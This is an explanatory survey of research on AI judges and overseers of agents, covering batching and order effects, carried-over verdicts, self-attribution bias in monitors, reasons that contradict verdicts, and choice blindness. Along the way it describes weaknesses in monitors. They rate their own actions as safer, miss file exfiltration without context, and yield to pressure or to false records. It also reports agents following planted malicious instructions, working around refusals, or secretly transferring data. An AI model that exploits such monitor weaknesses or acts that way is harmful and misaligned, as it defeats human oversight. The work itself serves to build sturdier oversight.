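*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on written reasons. Judge models checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria and explained each verdict. A larger model then assessed whether each explanation supported its verdict. When a judge with 3 billion parameters handled all the criteria in one call instead of separately, the share of explanations that supported their verdicts fell substantially. Results for a judge with 20 billion parameters were mixed. All the criteria in a call concerned the same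 answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of the faulty explanations described another criterion in the call.

### Why voting leaves many flips

Xie and Alanwar tried to reduce flips by judging each batch in up to nine different orders and taking the majority verdict for each item. For Qwen3-4B on harm, the flip rate between two random batchings fell from 13.3% to 6.9%. Across all five models, 52% to 60% of the flips on harm and grading remained, even with nine times as many model calls.

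One reason is that voting does little to make verdicts consistent on evenly balanced items. Suppose nine votes are independent. If each vote has an 80% chance of flagging an item, the majority flags it 98% of the time, and two such majorities conflict only 4% of the time, compared with 32% for single verdicts. If each vote has a 60% chance, the majority flags the item 73% of the time, and the chance of a conflict falls only from 48% to 39%.

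The nine votes are not fully independent, because every order of a batch contains the same neighbours. If those neighbours make an item more likely to be flagged, they tend to do so in all nine orders. Xie and Alanwar estimate that 42% to 45% of the flips would remain even if batch membership had no effect, and they attribute the rest to the shared neighbours.

Voting over batches with different neighbours also averages out the effect of batch membership, but it gives the verdict an item usually gets in a batch, which may differ from the verdict it gets alone. With a single batch, 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions differed from those on single items. After a majority vote over fifteen batches, 8.4% to 17.8% still did. The single-item verdict is not always better, since in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority agreed with the human label on more than half of the items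 where the two verdicts differed.

### One item per prompt

Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and using a cache to reduce the cost. A cache stores the model's computations for the start of a prompt, so later calls that begin the same way can reuse them at a lower price. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in each item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The table gives the input cost per item, in tokens at the normal price, with an invented example where S = 5,000, L = 100, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

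| Method | Cost per item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 5,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached prefix | cS + L | 600 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 300 |
| Batch, cached prefix | cS/k + L | 120 |

In this example, the cache cuts the cost of separate prompts by 88%, though batches remain cheaper. Separate prompts with a cache cost less than batches without one if c is below 1/k (0.04 here). Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens on their current models, and the price is close to zero for people who run models on their own hardware. The formulas leave out the tokens the model writes and the one-time cost of filling the cache. Commercial caches require a prefix of at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, and all the shared text has to come before the item.

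Frohmann and colleagues offer an alternative for people who can train their own model. They penalize the model during training when it gives the same document different scores in different orders. After this training, the model's selection of documents from a single order was more stable than an untrained model's selection from averaging over ten orders. The training reduces the dependence on order but doesn't eliminate it.

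Judging items separately also gives up the benefits of comparison. In one case from *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a model reviewed four answers together. Three explained the underlying mechanism, while the fourth asserted a ranking of chemical reactivity without support, and the model flagged only that one. It might not have noticed the missing support if it had seen the answer alone. For easy tasks such as star ratings, batching may be an acceptable saving, but Xie and Alanwar advise users to measure how often batched verdicts agree with single-item ones.

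The overseers of coding agents described earlier review one request at a time, but the history in the prompt can still include other actions and, in some designs, the overseer's own earlier verdicts.

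## Do earlier decisions carry over into later ones?

An overseer can also judge items one after another in one conversation, where each new item appears below the earlier items and the verdicts on them. As in a batch, both the earlier items and the earlier verdicts can affect the next verdict.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how much such a history matters. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions in three domains: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each domain had 21 test items, some clearly good, some clearly bad and some borderline. Each history had 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models judged every item ten times with no history and ten times after each kind of history. The main experiment took 84,088 calls.

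### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's bias score compares how often a model gives a target answer r* with and without the history:

BS = P(r* | history) − P(r* | no history)

The target is "yes" after a history of mostly "yes" answers and "no" after the other two kinds of history. A positive score after a lopsided history therefore means the model moved toward the more common answer in that history.

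The average score was −0.054. Temkit describes this as a shift of about five percentage points toward "no" and as evidence that models follow the prevailing answer in the conversation. But the formula implies a different interpretation, as the scores for each kind of history show.

| History | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
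| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

All three histories raised the models' rate of "yes" answers, by about nine points on average. The five-point figure averages two falls in the "no" rate with a rise in the "yes" rate, which partly cancel out. The "yes" rate was about six points higher after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one, the opposite of what would happen if the models followed the history.

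Other results in the same paper support this reading. On code review, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of starting its answer with "yes" was 0.13 without a history and higher after either a mostly-"yes" or a mostly-"no" history. Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly. Nano also rejected five rude or inflammatory comments in all ten trials without a history, then approved them in all ten after a mostly-"no" history. Its stated reasons were about the comments, for example that one expressed an opinion without breaking any guidelines, and gave no sign that the history had changed the verdict. In the study's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, the summary of an earlier analysis still reads "Assimilation, not contrast".

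### How large the effect is

A history of earlier decisions changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations tested. The figure was 29% for code review, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Ten answers to the same item without a history agreed 97% of the time on average, so chance probably explains only a small part of the changes.

A model's answers moved more on items it was unsure about. The average bias score was −0.135 on items where its ten answers without a history were most divided, compared with −0.041 where they were unanimous. Cohen's d, calculated here as the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was −0.36 for the most divided items and −0.15 for the unanimous ones. These averages mix the two targets, so they show only roughly how large the effect is.

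The length of the history had practically no correlation with the bias score from 5 to 50 turns. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five turns, so the bias may reach its full size after one. In a separate test, however, Llama's probability of answering "yes" rose between 5 and 50 turns, by 0.04 after mostly-"no" histories and 0.13 after mostly-"yes" ones.

Earlier judgments mattered more than earlier text in general. In Temkit, fifty balanced code reviews lowered the share of "no" answers by 30 points for Nano and 45 for Llama, while fifty factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, lowered it by 5 and 18. Temkit also concludes that the position of mostly-"no" turns doesn't matter, but the effect of balanced reviews weakens that conclusion. The paper tested position by putting five mostly-"no" turns at the start of a fifty-turn conversation, at the end, or spread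 through it, with the other 45 turns balanced. The share of "no" answers fell by 36 to 39 points in each case. Balanced histories alone had about the same effect on these two models, so the five turns may have added nothing in any position.

The size of the overall effect depends on the roughly 7% of responses that Temkit could not classify as a clear "yes" or "no", most of which came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. The overall d is −0.17 without them. It could range from −0.025 to −0.32 depending on how they are filled in, though both extremes are unlikely.

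In a follow-up, three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their own earlier verdicts as the history. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit presents this as self-reinforcing drift, but the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, so a perfect overseer would have produced a similar rise. Temkit acknowledges this problem in an appendix. On average, the verdicts in this order hardly differed from those given without a history (a bias score of −0.015). When good and bad items alternated, the rise disappeared, but the bias score was further from zero, at −0.116. The experiment therefore gives little support to Temkit's advice to alternate them. The advice to use a fresh context for high-stakes items holds whichever way a history moves the verdicts.

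*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) provides a statistical model in which each verdict can depend on the verdicts just before it, on whether the item came first, and on how strict the judge is in that batch. The model could separate these influences. In its terms, the change after a balanced history resembles a first-item effect, and the gap between mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories is a contrast between successive items.

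### Past verdicts and past facts

The earlier answers in Temkit's histories were all correct, so a history of mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad items. Either the verdicts or the items could have influenced the next answer. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. The models decided refund and claim requests under a written policy, with three similar past cases in the prompt. These cases came from a database and were not the model's own decisions.

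In one case, a customer wanted a refund from the game store Steam after an update removed a game's advertised co-op mode. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six trials when the three past cases had ended in denial, and in all six when the same cases had ended in approval. For one of those approvals, it cited "similar past cases" and a rule allowing discretionary refunds in its stated reason.

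On 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. On policies the researchers had invented, the increase was 31 to 54 points across three models.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker beside stronger ones. For example, a customer who played for three hours stands out when every other customer played for less than two.

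Comparing a request with past cases could be useful if it drew attention to a real weakness in the request. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests without seeing any past cases. The facts of the past cases lowered the overseer's approval by about 25 points for requests these people would approve and by 23 points for those they would deny. A useful comparison should have lowered approval mainly for requests they would deny, but with only 40 requests, the difference between the groups is very uncertain.

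The recorded decisions mattered much less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the decisions then moved approval by 9 points instead of 43, while the facts still moved it by 22 points in the other direction. This may explain Temkit's result, because the earlier items in those conversations were not near-copies of the test item. The contrast with bad items could therefore have outweighed the effect of the "no" verdicts.

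### A score left over from an earlier round

Some systems ask a judge to score a draft, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then judge the new version. The old score may still be in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured what it does there. Eight models scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. They did so under three conditions:

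- the task, the answer and the scoring guide only;
- the same, with a note that the answer was a revision;
- the same, with the note, an attempt number and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4. The table compares the third condition with the first. Here d is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Model | Change in score | d | Change in acceptance (points) |
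|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though for two of them the change was tiny. The effect was weakest for code review.

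It is unclear whether the prior score itself caused the change, because the third condition also added the attempt number. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 had a 93% probability of giving a 5 in the first condition and almost always gave a 4 in the third. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made hardly any difference. On a summary, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27.

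Lowering a score after seeing a low earlier one can be reasonable, because a genuine low score is some evidence about a draft, and nothing available to the models indicated that this one was random. But a system can't use a second judgment as an independent check if the judge can see the first.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. Accuracy on the other 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers supplied a wrong label.

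One attempted remedy was to make the model analyse each criterion before giving a verdict, and the other was to tell it to disregard earlier scores. On one summary, neither helped. The score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with the analysis and 0.46 with the warning. On the 219 messages, accuracy with the warning was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, but with the analysis it still fell by 5.5 points. Removing the earlier score avoids the problem without depending on how a model responds to a warning.

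An earlier verdict may sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts for itself. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the agent's working environment confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly. It still failed the agent, because the prompt contained a false verdict attributed to an expert who had screened the work. Without that verdict, the judge made the same check and passed the agent.

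### Opinions from other agents

When several agents discuss a question before one gives the final answer, the judge of that answer may see the discussion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the rating. An agent answered a question, saw statements from six invented peers, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once with the peers' statements and once without.

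The discussion changed the agent's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a separate classifier scored how strongly each answer supported a chosen false claim. The average score was 14% when the agent answered again without peers, 33% when all six peers made the false claim, and 9% when all six were correct.

To measure the effect on the ratings, Guerra and colleagues fitted a model in which judge j's tendency to give answer i a high rating is

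α(θ − β) + γd

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers, and d is 1 if they are all correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. A positive γ means that the judge rates the same answer higher when its peers are all correct and lower when they are all wrong.

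On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. It was also negative for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. Showing the discussion would therefore make bad peers look more harmful with Mistral as the judge and less harmful with Gemma. We can't tell from the sign of γ whether a judge agrees with the peers, because the model does not include whether the answer agrees with them.

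These judges often could not tell whether an answer was correct. They gave correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer. A judge with little knowledge of the subject has more reason to rely on the rest of the prompt, so the effect may be smaller for a judge that can verify the answer.

### An action presented as the model's own

Some developers ask an agent to review what it has just done, in the same conversation. This is simple, and caching keeps the cost low. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewing in the same conversation makes the review more lenient. In their baseline, a model rated an action that appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the action appeared as the model's own output, either in an earlier reply or in the same reply as the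 rating.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for software faults and then rated whether they were correct, and researchers checked the ratings against the software's own tests. When GPT-5 rated the patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply and to 0.89 when it was in the same reply as the rating, mainly because GPT-5 rated failing patches higher. In another test, some models had followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it was presented as the model's own.

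Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Equally large increases in rated risk were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being forced to click it.

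Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. The patch's position in the conversation mattered much more, chiefly when the model had written the patch itself. A reader commenting on the researchers' post, *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked whether the cause might be that the action appears in the context twice. Repetition can't be the main explanation for the patch results, because the bias was weak or absent when another model's patch appeared in the same position.

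This also makes the bias easy to miss. A developer may test a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions, find no problem, and then deploy it to review its own actions. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown. They recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context. The coding products described earlier do something similar when they call a separate reviewer.

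### When the overseer needs the history

A new call can still include a history, and sometimes the overseer needs one. Suppose the agent in the worked example copies the customer addresses into a file called notes.txt, compresses the file, and uploads the archive to a public link. Copying and compressing are routine, and the upload looks harmless to an overseer that doesn't know what the archive contains. The overseer needs to see the sequence to recognize that customer data is leaving the company.

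*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent was secretly transferring files. A monitor that saw only the agent's low-level actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, judged the task harmless, but one that also saw the agent's written reasoning recognized the transfer as malicious.

The evidence can also build up gradually. In a case from *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), an agent finished adjusting a computer's volume at step 4 but kept taking steps that looked like plausible checks. None was suspicious enough on its own to trigger the monitor. But the monitor also kept a running total of small deviations, and it intervened at step 6, when the total reached 0.21, above its threshold of 0.20.

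A strictly fresh context leaves out everything that came before, so it removes this evidence along with the contamination. The earlier upload would no longer influence the verdict on the unit tests, but the overseer would also not see the contents of notes.txt.

A developer can tell evidence from contamination by asking whether changing the earlier material would change the correct verdict. If notes.txt had held a public press release, the upload would have been acceptable, so the overseer should take the file's contents into account. But its verdict on an unrelated action ten minutes earlier has no bearing on the upload, so any influence from that verdict is contamination. The experiments above with random prior scores and reversed refund decisions are tests of this kind.

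This suggests a middle course in which each item gets a new call that includes the earlier actions and their results but leaves out the earlier verdicts, scores and reasons. OpenAI follows this pattern when it clears the Codex reviewer's own history but still sends it a transcript of the agent's work. Past cases can still influence the overseer, since their facts shifted DeepSeek's decisions even when no verdicts were attached. Some earlier verdicts are also relevant. If the overseer has just blocked an upload and the agent tries to email the same file, the earlier block shows that the agent is working around a refusal.

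Guerra and colleagues propose that a judge first rate an answer without the surrounding discussion, then report whether seeing the discussion changes the rating. An overseer of agents could do the same with the history of earlier actions, though this would require a second call. When the two verdicts differ, an auditor can check which earlier action accounts for the change. If it is the copying of the address file, the overseer has used the history as intended.

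## Does the reason support the verdict?

A fresh context keeps other items from influencing a verdict, but the stated reason may still not support that verdict. An overseer can approve an action and then describe a danger that calls for blocking it. The match between reason and verdict is the easiest of the four relations to check, because the auditor needs only those two things and doesn't have to know which verdict was correct.

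### Contradictions in code review

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. The functions came from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct and a faulty version. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a brief explanation after the answer. The longest prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code.

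GPT-4o then labelled each pair of verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear. Its instructions were to judge only whether the explanation supported the verdict, not whether the code was correct. A contradiction could be an approval with an unfavourable explanation, like the approved upload in the variations on the worked example. It could also be a rejection with a favourable explanation, such as blocking the unit tests "because they use made-up data and send nothing".

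The table shows how many explanations were contradictory or unclear for several combinations of model and collection. Each percentage is that count divided by the number of programs reviewed.

| Model | Collection | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 11 (3%) | 17 (5%) |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 10 (1%) | 17 (2%) |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 3 (4%) | 5 (6%) |
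| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 60 (6%) | 89 (8%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 44 (13%) | 23 (7%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 141 (13%) | 97 (9%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 0 (0%) | 8 (10%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuixBugs | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | QuixBugs | 2 (3%) | 18 (23%) |

The percentages in the last column are less certain, because the longest prompt required an explanation only for rejections. GPT-4o also labelled its own explanations, which may have helped its score.

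The table counts unclear explanations as well as direct contradictions, which were rarer. GPT-4o had 61 direct contradictions, Llama 98, Gemini 147 and Mistral 158, or between 2% and 5% of the programs reviewed if these totals cover both prompts. Of GPT-4o's contradictions, 93% were rejections with favourable explanations. Approvals with unfavourable explanations made up 88% of Gemini's, 73% of Llama's and 72% of Mistral's. Claude's were more evenly divided between the two kinds.

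An approval with an unfavourable explanation is the more dangerous mismatch in an automated pipeline, because the software acts on the approval and the warning stays in a log that people may never read.

When a verdict and its explanation contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. GPT-4o's favourable explanations may often have been right, because the model was far too strict. It rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to supply a fix as well. The verdict came first in every answer, so the text of the explanation can't have caused this increase. Asking for an explanation was enough to make a "no" more likely, and the model sometimes then found nothing wrong with the code. Gemini and Mistral, however, rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs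 when they had to explain their verdicts.

In most wrong rejections, the explanation did not contradict the verdict. GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and Mistral together produced about 145 rejections with favourable explanations, while the five models wrongly rejected correct programs 4,190 times. The main complaint was faulty logic in 48% of the wrong rejections and failure to meet a requirement the task had never stated in 14%. Such complaints would justify a rejection if they were true, so checking whether the explanation agrees with the verdict would not catch these errors.

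Jin and Chen tried to catch these cases by testing the corrected code that came with a rejection. If the original and the "corrected" program both passed the tests and behaved identically, the correction was unnecessary, and they changed the verdict to yes. They did the same if the original passed and the correction failed. On average across the models, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, and slightly raised the share of faulty programs accepted. But the method relied partly on the tests supplied with HumanEval and MBPP, and a developer who has good tests could run them on the original program instead. The approach is more useful where the reason contains a claim that software can check.

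Agreement is harder to define when the verdict is a score. In two cases from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model and expert grading of students' mathematics, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The reason didn't contradict the score outright, because graders can deduct different amounts for the same error. Only the marking scheme showed that the deduction was too small. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in seven of eight settings, explanations supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported scores from 0 to 10.

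### Recovering the verdict from the reason

Another way to measure agreement is to hide the verdict and see whether a reader can work it out from the reason. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve judge models. The judges compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, they wrote a reason and then chose answer A, answer B or a tie. Human annotators had already judged the same pairs on these criteria and explained their choices.

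The researchers used a natural-language-inference (NLI) model to infer a verdict from the judge's reason. This is a small model that takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers paired the reason with each of three statements: that A is better than B, that B is better than A, and that they are equally good. They took the statement the reason was most likely to imply, by the model's estimate, as the implied verdict and compared it with the judge's actual verdict.

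In one case, the judges compared two answers about the unique selling points of a survey tool. The human annotator preferred A for its richer detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B because A confused the general benefits of online software with features that set one product apart. The NLI model gave a probability of 0.99 that this reason implied B was better, so the reason supported Gemini's verdict, though not the human's.

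Across criteria and six languages, the verdict implied by the reason matched the actual one 87% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78% for GPT-5, 73% for Qwen3-32B, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B. The figure for human annotators' reasons was 83%, so even good reasons don't score 100%. Mikhailov and colleagues left out the seventh language, Yoruba, because the NLI model performed so poorly on it. The model classified all 13 human reasons stating that "Response B is the best in every respect" as favoring A.

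To check the NLI model, the researchers read 390 of the judges' reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the questions or answers. They agreed with the model's classification 72% of the time. Agreement was 83.6% when the model gave one statement a probability of at least 0.5, and 60.5% otherwise. Two human readers of the same reasons agreed with each other 92% of the time.

Agreement between the human readers and the NLI model also varied by judge, from 54% for Qwen3-32B to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes the ranking of judges unreliable. Let s be the share of a judge's reasons that really express its verdict, and a the share of its reasons that the NLI model reads correctly. If misreadings are equally likely to fall on either of the other two options, the measured agreement m is

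m = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − a)/2

The last term covers reasons that express a different verdict but that the NLI model misreads as matching. Suppose two judges are equally good, with s = 0.9. If a is 0.95 for one and 0.54 for the other, their measured scores are 86% and 51%. Gemini and Qwen actually scored 87% and 73%, a much smaller gap, so misreading alone could account for it.

The figures for individual judges are rough, because each rests on only 24 to 39 reasons. Some of the disagreement also comes from the judges rather than the NLI model. In 30 of the 109 mismatches, the human reader could not tell which answer the reason favoured either. A fair comparison would need people to read a larger sample from each judge.

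### Reasons for correct and wrong verdicts

The result for wrong verdicts, meaning those that differ from the human annotator's preference, also depends on the reader. In the sample that people checked, human readers recovered the judge's verdict from 85% of the reasons for correct verdicts and 87% of those for wrong ones. The NLI model recovered it from 79% and 70%, so only its results suggest that judges explain their mistakes less coherently.

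The human readers inferred the correct verdict from the reasons for wrong verdicts only 2% of the time. For the remaining 11%, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. The judges had written coherent arguments for the answers they chose.

Some of this agreement is trivial, because a reason that begins "Response B is better because" states the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore deleted every sentence that contained a word expressing preference or equality, such as "better" or "tie". This changed 28% of the reasons. For wrong verdicts, the NLI model still recovered the judge's choice from the remaining text 59% of the time and the human's choice 23% of the time.

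Reasons for wrong verdicts covered less of what the human annotators had written in their own reasons, with an average score of 21% to 23%, compared with 36% to 39% for correct verdicts. Detecting this difference requires an independent account of what should have decided the case, such as an expert's checklist.

Calling some of these verdicts wrong may be too strong. One annotator chose each preference and a colleague reviewed it, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two answers sounds more natural.

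### Reasons written after the verdict

The judges in *PRIMEAPE* wrote their reasons first, while the code reviewers gave their verdicts first. Zhang and colleagues compared the two orders directly and found that, in seven of eight settings, explanations written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before it.

The result makes sense if a model that has already given a verdict writes its explanation to fit. When the reasoning comes first, the model can argue for one conclusion and then state another. The verdict-first order was also the most accurate in five of the eight settings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken analysis can lead it to the wrong verdict. So a developer can't assume that reasoning first gives better verdicts. High agreement also doesn't mean that the reasons influenced the verdicts, since agreement was usually higher when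 the reasons were written after the verdicts.

If a model fits its reason to the verdict in front of it, it might also justify a verdict it never gave. Psychologists have studied whether people do this.

### Choice blindness in people

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

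The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show which individuals were influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

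People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they reported in an interview afterwards. They explained their supposed choice of the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) later replied to critics in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, where they presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

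Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this method to comparisons of chatbot answers, which companies pay people to make when collecting training data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of these pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. They let 91% of the 200 swaps pass without objection.

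In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by referring to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second answer for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure counts swaps that people did not report, and some people may have noticed a swap without objecting. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants. Nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap at the time. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence, from pupil size and behaviour, that people detect some swaps without saying so. Many of the choices may also have meant little to Wu's participants, who agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

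### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer from each pair and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that answer stronger. The model's real choice and explanation were still in the context.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases and usually pointed out that they had chosen the other answer. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Models were more likely to accept it when their original choice differed from the human label. Wu treats these choices as weak preferences, though a model can hold a firm preference that people don't share.

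In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 chose answer B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu then congratulated it on preferring A, it accepted the false statement, writing that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and criticizing B. The model corrected the other 99 false statements in the pilot. But an auditor who saw only the new choice and the new explanation would have found nothing wrong, because the explanation supported the choice.

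In another condition, the models first gave only the label for their choice, without an explanation. Acceptance of false statements then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly all of them, and one accepted fewer than before.

Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by comparing it with their earlier text, rather than by monitoring their own preferences. The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The label was still in the context, so a model could have detected the swap by checking the label alone, whereas participants in the human experiment had no record of their choice to consult. A model that accepted the false statement may have missed the conflict or simply gone along with what the user seemed to want.

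### Yielding to explicit pressure

Accepting a false account of an earlier choice is different from changing one's mind when someone objects. Wu tested the latter separately, by telling the model correctly which answer it had chosen and then adding that the other was much better and that it should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (A coding error had mixed the two manipulations for the remaining two models, so Wu excluded them.)

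Many of the models that refused to accept a false record still abandoned their real choice under mild pressure, so a developer can't test for one weakness by measuring the other. An overseer that correctly reports having blocked an upload may still approve it after a user insists that the upload is fine. The log would at least show that the verdict changed and what the user wrote just before. But if the overseer accepts a calm, false claim that it had approved the upload, its new reason may read as though it had held that view all along.

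Giving in isn't always a fault, because a user may be right. But the message in this experiment contained no argument, only an opinion.

### A reason for any recorded verdict

The swaps in Wu's experiment were detectable because the true choice was in the context. An overseer's log often lacks this protection. If a system stores only verdicts and a user later asks why the overseer blocked an action, the software sends the action and the recorded verdict to the model in a new call, and the model writes an explanation. The prompt is the model's only source for the earlier verdict.

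An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how much that record matters. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly, without writing it down. When they later asked which one it had chosen, its answers across runs were spread over all ten. It had no earlier choice to remember, because the text up to that point was the same in every run and so left the model in the same state. In another version, the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the model gave that answer with a probability of about 99.9%.

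If an overseer blocked the unit tests but the record wrongly shows that it approved them, an overseer asked to explain that verdict would have no memory of the block with which to correct the record. It might notice that approval was a poor decision, but that would be a new judgment of the tests. Even when the record is accurate, the model writes the explanation afterward to fit the recorded verdict, so the reason can agree with the verdict perfectly and still be invented.

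Such a reason can still be useful, since it may give a sound argument for the block that a user can check against the action. But it isn't a report of how the overseer reached its verdict. A reason that the overseer writes in the same answer as its verdict is more likely to be one, though that isn't guaranteed.

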